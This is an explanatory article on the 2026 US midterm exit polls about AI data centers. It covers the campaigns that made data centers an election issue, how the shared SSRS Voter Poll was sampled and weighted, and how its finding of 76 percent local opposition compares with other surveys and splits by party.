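# Exit polls on AI and local data centers in the 2026 US midterm elections

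## How did data centers become an issue in the 2026 US midterms?

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, exit pollsters asked American voters for the first time about artificial intelligence as an election issue. One question was about data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that run AI systems, and another was about which party voters trusted to handle AI. Exit pollsters interview people who are voting, traditionally at the door of the polling place and now also online and by phone. News organizations use the answers to learn who backed which candidate and why, because ballots are secret and the count shows only the totals.

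Data centers were a new subject for exit polls. As recently as 2024, few Americans knew what a data center was, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026).

### The election of November 3

A midterm election falls halfway through a president's four-year term, so the presidency is not on the ballot. In 2026, voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 seats in the Senate, and 36 states elected governors. Governors matter at least as much as Congress for data centers, because states and towns make most of the decisions about building them.

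Democrats won control of both chambers. They will hold at least 260 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12. In the Senate, Democrats took nine seats from Republicans and will have a 56–44 majority from January, counting two independents who sit with them. This was the party's largest midterm gain in the Senate since 1958, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

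Democrats also gained six governorships. They held 24 of the 50 before the vote (Gooding, *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout*, 2026) and will hold 30 after it (PBS News, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Democrat since 1998 elected governor in Alaska*, 2026). Two of the states that changed hands, Texas and Ohio, had seen some of the loudest arguments over data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, and became the first Democrat to win the office since 1990 (Associated Press, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*, 2026). In Ohio, Democrat Amy Acton won the governorship and Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat.

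Republicans also faced rising prices, an unpopular war with Iran and a president with approval ratings in the low thirties. The president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War. The size of the Democratic victory therefore does not, by itself, show how people felt about data centers.

### What a data center is, and who approves one

The data centers in dispute are mostly "hyperscale" centers, which industry analysts define as having at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of space and a power rating above 100 megawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A hundred megawatts would supply about 80,000 American households, and some new sites are ten times as large. Half or more of the electricity runs the computing equipment, and most of the rest cools it. The buildings have grown partly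 because training a large AI model takes many specialized chips running together near maximum power for long periods.

Data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and some projections put the share as high as 12 percent by 2028. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2024 that AI accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the energy that data centers used.

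Water use depends partly on how a center is cooled. Many centers evaporate water in cooling towers, while others rely more on air and use less. The International Energy Agency estimates that the average 100-megawatt center in the United States directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households, compared with 80,000 households for electricity. The effect on a town can still be large. In one Oregon city, Google's data centers accounted for nearly 30 percent of water consumption.

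Levy reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. Their search for large tracts of land has taken them deep into rural areas. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) are building a complex at a planned cost of $165 billion.

A data center needs approval from more than one office. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) describes the steps in one state. A developer usually starts with the city or county, which controls zoning. If the project fits the existing zoning, officials check the plans against the rules, generally without a public hearing. If it does not, the local government has to decide whether to rezone, and its planning commission holds a hearing. The developer also needs building and fire permits, a supply of electricity, and often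 a state air permit for backup generators. A project that develops its own water source needs state approval for it, and the state's utility commission reviews certain very large power contracts.

Federal agencies play a smaller part. State and local governments typically decide where a data center can be built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, although some of the power plants and pipelines that serve a center need federal permits.

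States can also use taxes to influence data center development. Thirty-eight states offer incentives to attract data centers, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI data centers are popping up everywhere. What exactly do they do?*, and a governor or legislature can withdraw them.

Local and state governments have not always agreed about data centers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts two decisions. In the spring of 2026, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project, more than twice the area of Manhattan, despite local protests. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a temporary statewide ban on building new data centers.

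The think tank Brookings argued in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) that people who worry about AI can do little about how companies release it, but can fight a data center that needs local permits. This is plausible, though it applies best where a project needs rezoning, because residents may never get a hearing if the zoning already allows it.

### From zoning disputes to campaign ads

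The first statewide signs that data centers could influence voters came in November 2025. Abigail Spanberger, who wanted technology companies to pay their "fair share" toward a stronger grid, won the governorship of Virginia, and Mikie Sherrill won New Jersey's after championing legislation with a similar aim. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the Public Service Commission. That result is the most telling of the three because the commission sets utility rates. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described the results as an early glimpse of a possible issue for 2026, but conceded that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

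Public opinion then shifted quickly, from a roughly even split in one September 2025 survey to heavy opposition by the following spring, and politicians who had courted the industry began to retreat. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused new tax breaks for data centers in May 2026. An independent report had estimated that the tax breaks led to over $1 billion in lost revenue the previous year. In June, more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centers. In *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*, The Philadelphia Inquirer called it the first such ban in the nation.

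In June, few candidates in competitive races wanted to call for a moratorium on data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, worried that candidates who did would leave the rules to be written by people who wanted no rules. By early August he was calling for state and federal moratoriums, and days later he narrowly won his primary.

In July, Hochul ordered a one-year halt on large data centers, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Acton proposed a "conditional moratorium" for Ohio the same month. In August, her Republican opponent, the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, called for a moratorium that would last until the state passed new legislation. He told voters that data centers were the second most common concern he heard from Ohioans, after property taxes.

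Candidates who campaigned on data centers had mixed results in other August primaries. In Michigan's 7th Congressional District, William Lawrence beat two more moderate Democrats. In *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026), he said that he had not planned to campaign on data centers, but that voters kept raising them and developers had proposed four in the district since he entered the race. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won the Republican nomination for an open House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers". But in Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a full moratorium and had led in recent polls, lost the Democratic nomination for governor to David Crowley. Data centers were one of several themes in these contests, and were not the centerpiece of El-Sayed's campaign, for instance, so the primaries are better evidence of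 what candidates thought voters wanted than of what decided the vote.

Abbott's change of course in Texas was the most conspicuous. He had once called the state "the epicenter of AI development", and Hinojosa made that record a central target of her campaign. In August he turned against developers, saying they had failed to work with state and local governments. Accounts differ on how far he went. *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that he had made Texas the second state to pause construction, while Brookings said he had endorsed an "audit" while the state studied the effects. Levy described a ban in New York but not in Texas. He wrote that Abbott ordered regulators to make sure data centers did not raise Texans' electricity bills, and promised tougher laws the next year, including an end to a tax break worth more than $1 billion annually. Hinojosa dismissed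 the change as an election-time ploy.

Candidates in both parties faced attacks for courting the data center industry. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican running against Governor Josh Shapiro, said he was "rolling out the red carpet" for the industry. Shapiro imposed new restrictions on it in August. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee, Tom Tiffany, ran ads against a Democrat he called "data center David Crowley". Axios reported in *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* that Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling his opponent, Republican Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Husted had recruited the industry for years as the state's lieutenant governor.

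### Where each side stood before the vote

President Donald Trump kept defending data centers while candidates of both parties backed away from them. In the summer of 2025 he signed an order to speed up their construction, and he regarded them as essential to beating China in AI. In August 2026 he conceded that they could use "a little public relations help", but said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want one for the jobs and tax revenue.

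The tax argument is strong for a town with little other industry, but the gain depends on how much tax revenue the state has already given up, as the billion-dollar estimates from Ohio and Texas show. On jobs, the building-trades unions were the industry's best allies. Their members often came to crowded council meetings to answer residents' complaints, which company executives rarely did. Tim Burga, president of the Ohio AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, said the centers created good union work in construction, security and maintenance. Experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer estimated that construction jobs would number in the thousands but expected far fewer permanent ones. Any benefit from competing with China would go to the whole country rather than to the town beside the data center, but Box Elder's commissioners gave national security as one of their reasons for voting yes.

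The companies' main concession was over electricity. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI signed Trump's "ratepayer-protection pledge", which commits them to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require. They also promised training programs and community funds. AI companies put tens of millions of dollars into supporting friendly candidates. Republican strategists were still worried, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect the party's senators, told the industry in a letter that campaigns could not repair its "toxic brand" for it. Hochul thought it "wildly inappropriate" for the committee to coach companies on their message.

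Neither party had a single position. Among Republicans, Gray wanted a federal ban, Husted wanted the centers to offset their electricity use, and Byron Donalds, running for governor of Florida, rejected a yearlong moratorium. Democrats had led the push for regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national pause on construction. Many of their colleagues supported only making the companies pay for their own power, partly because of the unions. Chris Gibbs, who chairs the Ohio Democratic Party's rural caucus, thought becoming the party of "no" was shortsighted and preferred to help communities get better deals.

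It is somewhat unclear which party's candidates were more negative about data centers. Brookings, summarizing a *Washington Post* study of candidates' online posts, reported that Republicans were. Clara Ence Morse, a *Post* reporter, told Desjardins that Republicans had only just become more negative than positive, after Democrats already had. Morse was closer to the study, and her account also fits the order in which the best-known Republicans changed their positions. She added that, unlike on abortion or immigration, how liberal or conservative a candidate was did not yet predict their view of AI.

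## How was the exit poll carried out, and is it one poll or several?

CNN, NBC and CBS each reported that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their own community. The three networks were almost certainly reporting the same measurement, because they all get their exit poll results from the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducts for the big US television news networks and the Associated Press (AP).

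### One survey under several names

SSRS (2026) lists seven partners in the 2026 poll: ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News Media, NBC News, MS NOW (the cable channel formerly called MSNBC) and the AP. The BBC and the *Wall Street Journal* also signed up to report the results. The partners put their own names on the survey, which makes it look like several polls. The AP calls it the AP Voter Poll, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) credits "CBS News exit polls". SSRS first ran the poll in 2025, in three states and New York City, and CNN presented it as "CNN's Exit Poll" (Agiesta, *What to know about exit polls and how they’ve changed*).

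The partners share the questions as well as the interviews. The networks write the questionnaire together, according to SSRS's (2025) methods statement for the first poll, and Agiesta wrote that people answer the same questions online, by phone and on paper. SSRS draws the sample and weights the responses (counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the electorate). These details date from 2025, but the partners described the 2026 poll as a larger version of the same program, so separate questions or weights for each network are unlikely. Each newsroom chooses which results to publish and when. Because the percentages change during election night, two networks can show slightly different figures for the same question.

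The three matching figures are therefore no stronger evidence than one. If three independent polls had each found 76 percent, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, averaging them would have cut the margin to about 1 point. Their different methods would also have given some protection against a flaw in any one poll. But a flaw in the Voter Poll would affect all three figures equally.

### Why the AP and Fox left the shared poll and came back

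Television networks have shared exit polls for decades. CBS ran the first national exit poll in 1972, and rising costs led the networks to pool their efforts in 1989, according to Pew Research Center's *Exit polls, election surveys and more* (2018). The AP and Fox joined in the 1990s. After serious errors in 2000 and a computer failure in 2002, the group hired a new contractor, Edison Research.

By the time the AP and Fox left in 2017, critics had two main complaints about the Edison poll. It tended to overstate how many voters were young, nonwhite or college-educated, perhaps because older voters were less willing to fill out the questionnaire. It also depended on interviews at polling places, although only 60 percent of voters in 2016 reported voting in person on Election Day. Edison had added about 16,000 phone interviews with early and mail voters, compared with 85,000 interviews at polling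 places.

The AP had been testing alternatives for several years. With NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, the AP and Fox built a survey called VoteCast, which reached registered voters by phone and online. So from 2018 to 2024, Americans could get a somewhat different picture of the electorate depending on which channel they watched.

SSRS bought Edison in 2025, and that October it announced a survey that merged the two methods, with the AP and Fox back alongside the other networks (SSRS, 2025). David Scott, who runs election services at the AP, gave the practical reason in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026): pollsters needed to interview people at polling places on Election Day, but most Americans now vote in advance. The 2026 midterms were the first general election since 2016 in which the AP and all the networks used the same national poll.

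### Whom the poll reached

"Exit poll" is now a slightly misleading name, because only about a quarter of the interviews planned for 2026 were to take place at polling places. According to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an article by two AP journalists, SSRS would interview about 75,000 people across all 50 states by phone and online between October 22 and November 3. Interviewers would then question about 25,000 more at polling places on Election Day in 15 states. Six were in the Midwest (Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Iowa and Nebraska), four in the South (Texas, Florida, Georgia and North Carolina), three in the Northeast (Pennsylvania, New Hampshire and Maine) and two in the West (Nevada and Alaska).

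The 75,000 came from three sources. For the first, SSRS drew a random sample from state voter files, the official lists of registered voters, and mailed invitations. In 2025 it had invited extra people from groups its panel tends to miss, including voters under 30, people who had not voted in 2024 and likely strong supporters of Trump. The second source was the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group the firm recruits mostly by contacting randomly chosen addresses.

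The third and largest source was a panel run by another company, Verasight, which recruits some members at random, by mail or text message, and others through online advertising. Verasight (2026) counted 52,414 interviews with registered voters in the 11 days before the election, about 70 percent of the 75,000 that SSRS had planned. In 2025, the panel's planned share was 55 percent.

Statisticians are wary of panels that people can join by answering an advertisement, because those people may differ from other voters in ways nobody has measured. SSRS tries to limit this risk by checking each person against the voter file and adjusting the Verasight answers to resemble those from its random samples. In 2025, Verasight's interviews differed from the official results in six contests by an average of 1.5 points, and by 2.6 points at most. That record is encouraging, although the company made the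 comparison itself. Official results also can't be used to check what people said about data centers, only how they said they voted.

SSRS planned about 1,700 polling-place interviews per state. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) describes how interviewers stood outside randomly selected precincts and approached voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth person. Those who agreed filled out a short confidential questionnaire and put it in a box. In 2025, SSRS chose 30 precincts in each place, giving busier ones a greater chance of selection, and aimed for at least 50 questionnaires from each precinct.

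Some people took the survey before they had voted. SSRS contacted them again, starting at 5 p.m. on the day before the election, to ask whether they had voted, how and for whom. Some never replied. In 2025, SSRS kept them in the sample but weighted them by their estimated likelihood of having voted.

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), an AP story from election night, reports that the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, 20,000 fewer than the plan's two parts combined. One likely reason is that some registered voters took the survey and then did not vote. The national figures may also leave out some of the polling-place interviews, which the AP described as adding depth to the results for those 15 states. Either way, the 80,000 come from the same pool of interviews that the networks used, not from a separate AP sample.

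That pool also produced results for individual states. Besides the national poll, ABC News counted 45 state polls, one for each state electing a senator or governor.

### How SSRS weighted the answers

The 2025 methods statement gives the fullest account of the weighting, and the AP's outline of the 2026 poll is consistent with it. SSRS first weighted the two random samples, one from the voter files and one from its own panel, to match each state's registered voters on age, gender, race, education, region, party registration, and whether and how people had voted in earlier elections. If 15 percent of a state's registered voters are under 30 but only 10 percent of respondents are, each young respondent counts one and a half times.

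SSRS then added the Verasight interviews and weighted the combined sample to the same targets. Where the Verasight respondents still differed noticeably from the random samples, SSRS also weighted to the random samples' answers to some other questions. This step matters more in 2026 because Verasight supplied so many of the interviews.

At polling places, interviewers noted the sex, approximate age and race of the people they approached, including those who refused, so SSRS could give more weight to respondents from the groups that refused most often. It then combined all the interviews according to its estimate of how many people had voted by mail, early in person and on Election Day.

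Finally, once officials had reported the votes, SSRS weighted the survey again so that each candidate's share among respondents matched the actual result in the state.

### Early and final results

The partners agreed not to release any results before 5 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day. The first percentages came out soon afterward, while people were still voting in most of the country. Interviewers had not yet spoken to evening voters, SSRS was still contacting people who had taken the survey before voting, and the weights were based on estimates of who would turn out. New interviews and then actual vote totals replaced those estimates during the night. CBS News (2026) warned readers on election night that its results would keep updating, and its analysis the next morning carried a similar note (CBS News, 2026).

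CNN's figures of 76 percent against a local data center and 43 percent trusting neither party on AI were both early results, so they could have moved by a point or so. A larger change is unlikely, because the final weighting mainly affects questions that divide the parties sharply, such as approval of the president. If Democratic voters were 20 points more likely than Republican voters to oppose a local data center, and the early sample had 3 points too many Democratic voters and 3 points too few Republicans, correcting the sample would lower total opposition by only 0.6 points (3 percent of 20). The same reasoning applies to the 43 percent. Three days after the election, CBS News was still reporting "big majorities" against local data centers.

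### The margin of error

Even a perfectly run survey would miss the true figure slightly, because chance decides who ends up in the sample. The margin of error measures how far chance is likely to have moved a result. For a percentage from a weighted survey, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the result as a fraction (0.76 for 76 percent) and *n* is the number of people who answered the question. The 1.96 sets the level of confidence, so that if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within this margin of the true figure.

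The remaining term, *deff*, is the design effect, which measures how much precision the survey loses through its design and weighting. If half the respondents count once and the other half count three times, the design effect is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews are only as informative as 800 unweighted ones. Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026), a smaller poll that used Verasight's panel, had 1,591 respondents and a design effect of 1.45. This made it only as precise as an unweighted poll of 1,097 and raised its margin of error from 2.5 points to 3.

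SSRS expected design effects of 1.5 to 1.75 for its 2025 polls. A value of 2 is a reasonable assumption for the 2026 national poll, because it combined states that it had sampled at very different rates. For example, Alaskans made up 1.4 percent of Verasight's interviews but are only about 0.2 percent of Americans, so each Alaskan's answers have to count for much less in the national results. Interviewing dozens of people at one polling place also reduces precision somewhat, because neighbors tend to think alike.

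The number of people who answered the data center question may be well below 80,000, because exit pollsters do not always ask every voter every question. In 2016, only about 350 of Edison's nearly 1,000 polling places used the national questionnaire, and the rest used forms written for their state. If 5,000 people answered the data center question and the design effect was 2, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 5,000), or about 1.7 points. The table gives the margin for both findings at several sample sizes.

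| Number who answered | Margin for 76 percent | Margin for 43 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.7 points | ±4.3 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.7 points | ±1.9 points |
| 20,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.0 points |
| 80,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.5 points |

The majority against local data centers is too large to be due to chance at any of these sample sizes. The margin of error matters more for smaller groups, such as voters in one state or the independents among them, so the top row may apply to them.

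The formula also assumes random sampling, but much of this sample was not random. SSRS acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate a margin of error for a mixed sample like this one, and offers its margins as a general guide.

### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error covers only random error from sampling. It leaves out errors that would remain no matter how many people SSRS interviewed, which are probably the bigger concern with a sample this large.

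Most people invited to take a survey ignore it, and those who respond may have different opinions from those who don't. If opponents of data centers were 10 percent more likely than other voters to take part, true opposition of 74 percent would appear as 76 percent. A much larger distortion is hard to believe because the survey mostly asked about candidates and other issues. Opponents would have to be about three times as likely as other voters to take part for an even split to appear as 76 percent opposition.

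Matching the survey to the vote count gives the sample the right balance of Democratic and Republican voters, but it does not remove this kind of error. If the Republicans who answered disliked data centers more than those who refused, the final figure for opposition would still be too high.

The wording and order of questions can also change the answers. This is more likely with a subject that few Americans knew about two years earlier, since people without a settled opinion may react to the phrasing. A question about a data center in the respondent's own community measures something narrower than opinion about data centers in general.

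Weighting is another source of error. Many pollsters, including SSRS in 2025, weight partly by how people say they voted in the last presidential election. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting argue in *Total Recall Bias* that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so, and that weighting those who still do up to Trump's actual share of the vote gives them too much influence. They estimated that this shifts a typical poll on voting for Congress by about 2 points, or 1 point on a more cautious estimate. SSRS eventually weights the Voter Poll to the 2026 result, which should correct most of any imbalance between the parties, but the early results had not yet been weighted this way.

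## How many voters opposed a data center in their own community?

In CNN's early results, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their own community. The figure appears to have stayed the same as SSRS updated the survey. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of polls and local votes published five days after the election, gave 76 percent for both NBC and CBS. The AP, which used the same interviews, reported about three-quarters.

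At most 24 percent of voters were therefore in favor. The true share is lower if some of that 24 percent skipped the question or had no opinion.

The networks described the question as asking about a data center in the voter's "community", and voters had to decide how large an area that meant. Someone in Houston might have pictured the next street or the whole city, while someone in a rural county might have pictured a site 20 miles away.

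Tens of thousands of people probably answered the question. According to the counts in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), about 79,500 people answered basic questions such as age and party, and about 39,500 answered some others, such as whether anyone in the household belonged to a union, so SSRS apparently asked only half the sample some questions. If the data center question was one of these, its margin of error would be about 0.6 points, assuming a design effect of 2.

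### Cities, suburbs and rural areas

Rural voters are among the most likely to have a large data center proposed nearby, but majorities of urban and suburban voters also opposed local data centers, according to Lundry. The AP found majorities against them in both Republican and Democratic states, and CBS News reported "big majorities" in all the Senate battlegrounds.

Most city voters will never live beside a complex the size of the one in Box Elder County. Their opposition probably comes more from news coverage, campaign ads and worries about electricity than from any particular project.

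A majority can still be slim, and the gap between urban and rural voters may be sizable. If rural voters were a fifth of the electorate, and 55 percent of them and 81 percent of all other voters were opposed, overall opposition would be 76 percent. The state results are firmer, because even a 4-point margin of error would not overturn a large majority.

### Why other polls found less opposition

Lundry counted 145 polls on data centers in 2026. Several pollsters asked about a local data center and found less opposition than the exit poll did, sometimes less than a majority.

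*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent of American adults in a March Gallup poll opposed an AI data center in their local area, 48 percent strongly. Opposition was lower, at 49 percent, in another survey of American adults that also ended in March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

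The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a new data center in their area. It found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor, while the other 30 percent chose the middle option or gave no answer. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed, almost exactly Gallup's figure.

The same calculation brings most of the other polls closer to the exit poll. In June, Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,531 people and found that 57 percent would oppose a data center in their community and 14 percent would be comfortable with one nearby, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reported 63 percent of voters against and 27 percent in favor in July. In October, CNBC asked about a data center within 10 miles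 of the respondent's home and found 63 percent against and 13 percent in favor, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Two weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported 57 percent against and 35 percent in favor.

| Survey (2026) | Respondents | Location in the question | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
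|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Adults | Their area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Adults | Their community | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Adults | Their area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Emerson, July | Voters | In or near their community | 63% | 27% | 70% |
| CNBC, October | Voters | Within 10 miles of home | 63% | 13% | 83% |
| Voter Poll, November | Voters | Their community | 76% | At most 24% | At least 76% |
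| Rasmussen, November | Likely voters | Their community | 57% | 35% | 62% |

The last column may overstate how many people would oppose a data center if pressed, since those who choose a middle option are not necessarily opponents. But even if they split evenly, opposition would reach about 74 percent in Annenberg's summer survey and 75 percent in CNBC's. If exit poll voters had only two answers to choose from, as is common on a short questionnaire, 76 percent is about what one would expect from those two surveys. SSRS conducted both the Annenberg survey and the Voter Poll, so a difference between polling firms cannot explain the gap between their results.

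Polling voters instead of all adults probably matters less. Voters are better educated than the general population, and in Emerson's July poll opposition rose with education, from 37 percent of people with a high school degree to 72 percent of college graduates and 79 percent of those with postgraduate degrees. College graduates made up 47 percent of midterm voters in ABC News' results, roughly 10 points more than their share of adults. Even if graduates were 35 points more opposed than everyone else, that difference would raise total opposition by only about 3.5 points.

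Voters' ages, by contrast, point to lower opposition. People aged 65 and over cast about a third of the midterm vote, and they were the least opposed age group in Annenberg's summer survey, at 57 percent, compared with 70 percent of adults under 30.

The Rasmussen Reports poll is the hardest to reconcile with the exit poll. The two differ by 19 points, although both asked about the respondent's own community. Rasmussen surveyed 1,045 likely voters on November 15–17, with a margin of error of 3 points. Only 8 percent took neither side, so neither undecided respondents nor the margin of error can account for the difference.

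The difference isn't fully explained by Rasmussen's polls often showing better results for Republicans than other firms' polls, either, because 62 percent of Republicans in the exit poll were opposed, more than Rasmussen found among all likely voters. The wording may have mattered, because Rasmussen asked about a "proposal" to build a data center, which may sound more open to negotiation. Even so, opponents in Rasmussen's poll outnumbered supporters by 22 points, with 38 percent strongly opposed and 16 percent strongly in favor.

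### How distance and wording change the answers

Comparing polls is a poor way to learn whether people mind a data center more when it is closer. A Politico/Public First poll from the summer asked about one within 3 miles of the respondent's home. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported that 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters were opposed. Overall opposition was therefore only about four in 10, well below the 63 percent CNBC found for a data center within 10 miles. Since people are unlikely to object less to a nearer data center, the polls' differences in timing, samples and probably answer options evidently outweighed the effect of distance.

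A better test is to ask the same people about several places. Stockton University did this with New Jersey voters, as Lundry describes:

- On data centers nationally, voters split 40 percent to 40 percent.
- On data centers in New Jersey, 52 percent were opposed.
- On data centers in their own town, 65 percent were opposed.

Opposition to data centers was 25 points higher when voters were asked about their own town than when they were asked about the country, and differences between samples cannot explain the gap. Voters with no position on data centers nationally, who made up 20 percent of the sample, can account for only part of it. If all of them had joined the 40 percent who were already opposed, local opposition would have reached 60 percent, not 65. At least 5 percent of voters must therefore have supported data centers nationally but opposed one in their town. The share could be as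 high as 25 percent if everyone who objected nationally also objected locally.

People who answer three similar questions in a row, as in this test, can see what changes between them and may exaggerate the contrast. Still, a 25-point difference is large enough that the exit poll result should not be used to measure opinion about data centers in general. If the gap were the same nationwide, 76 percent opposition to a local data center would correspond to about 51 percent opposition to data centers overall.

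Answers also depend on what people are told about data centers first. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 49 percent favored a data center in their community and 40 percent did not, after the pollster described its "simple functions". Two months earlier, Gallup had found 71 percent opposed. Many people had little knowledge against which to judge the description. In a June poll, few people said they knew a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

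This suggests that the industry might win people over by explaining what data centers do. But a neutral-sounding description of a data center's functions omits its drawbacks, and residents facing a real proposal hear from their neighbors about power, water and noise. Even in this poll, more respondents were strongly opposed (22 percent) than strongly in favor (16 percent). The exit poll came after months of campaign ads, so fewer of its respondents would have been new to the subject.

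### How quickly opinion turned

Data centers were fairly popular until 2025. In national polls by Change Research, support for them fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to about 36 percent in April 2026. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby.

These figures come from different questions, so the best evidence of change is from pollsters who asked the same question twice. Emerson College Polling found that opposition among voters rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Annenberg found that opposition among adults rose from 49 percent to 61 percent between its spring and summer surveys, the largest shift on any of its AI questions. Both increases average about 3 points a month, which is very fast for public opinion.

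Opposition grew more slowly in the autumn, at least in Rasmussen's polls, where it rose from 52 percent in July to 57 percent in November. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so a 5-point change is only slightly larger than what chance could easily produce.

Most of the new opponents in the Emerson poll seem to have been neutral or unsure before. Support fell by 6 points, from 33 percent to 27 percent, while the share who were neutral or unsure fell by 15, from 25 percent to 10 percent. In Annenberg's surveys, support fell by 7 points and the share in the middle fell by 5. These are net changes, so some people may have moved the other way, but they are consistent with a public that had barely thought about data centers and then decided it opposed them.

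Between Emerson's two polls, opposition rose by 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees, 25 among college graduates and only 9 among people with a high school degree. This may be because people with more education tend to follow political news more closely and so heard about the dispute sooner. By August, support was falling in every demographic group, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026).

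Annenberg found no sign of a general turn against AI that could explain the change in opinion on data centers. In the spring, 42 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 39 percent in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. The change in opinion over those months had to do with the data centers themselves.

### Does "not in my backyard" describe the opposition?

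Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described a "moral panic" in which voters everywhere refused to have a data center in their backyard. "Not in my backyard" usually describes people who accept that society needs something, and often use it themselves, but want it built near someone else.

The Stockton poll shows that at least a few voters supported data centers nationally but opposed one in their own town. In the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of nonusers. Yet 60 percent of heavy users opposed a data center in their area, even though they benefit from data centers whenever they use a chatbot. That was about the same as the 64 percent of nonusers who opposed one.

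The label fits the rest of the opposition less well, because those voters reject data centers everywhere. In the Stockton poll, 40 percent of voters opposed data centers nationally, more than half the number who opposed one in their town. Traders Union reported that 64 percent of respondents to the June Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, more than the 57 percent who would oppose one in their community. The comparison is imperfect, because a person can dislike the pace and still accept data centers, but it suggests that the public didn't simply want them built somewhere else.

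National support for data centers also fell, and they became unpopular across the country in little more than a year. If people had only learned that a data center might come to their town, local opposition could have soared without any change in national support. "Not in my backyard" explains why opposition was higher when pollsters asked about the respondent's own town, but it does not explain the national decline.

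The harm people expect from a data center also matters. Noise, traffic and the loss of farmland affect people nearby, who would be spared if the project moved. Higher electricity bills can reach customers far from the site, so a household worried about its bill gains little if the data center goes to the next county. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, reports on an April poll in which the effect on community life mattered more to many Americans than power bills. That supports the backyard explanation for those respondents, although the poll came before most of the campaign advertising about electricity costs.

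## How did that opposition divide between the parties?

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data center in their own community, with opposition highest among Democrats. Lundry gives CBS News's figures as 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. CBS News also wrote that most Republicans were opposed.

These groups are based on what voters said they usually considered themselves, regardless of how they voted that day. In ABC News' results from the morning after the election, 34 percent said Democrat, 33 percent said Republican and 33 percent said independent or something else.

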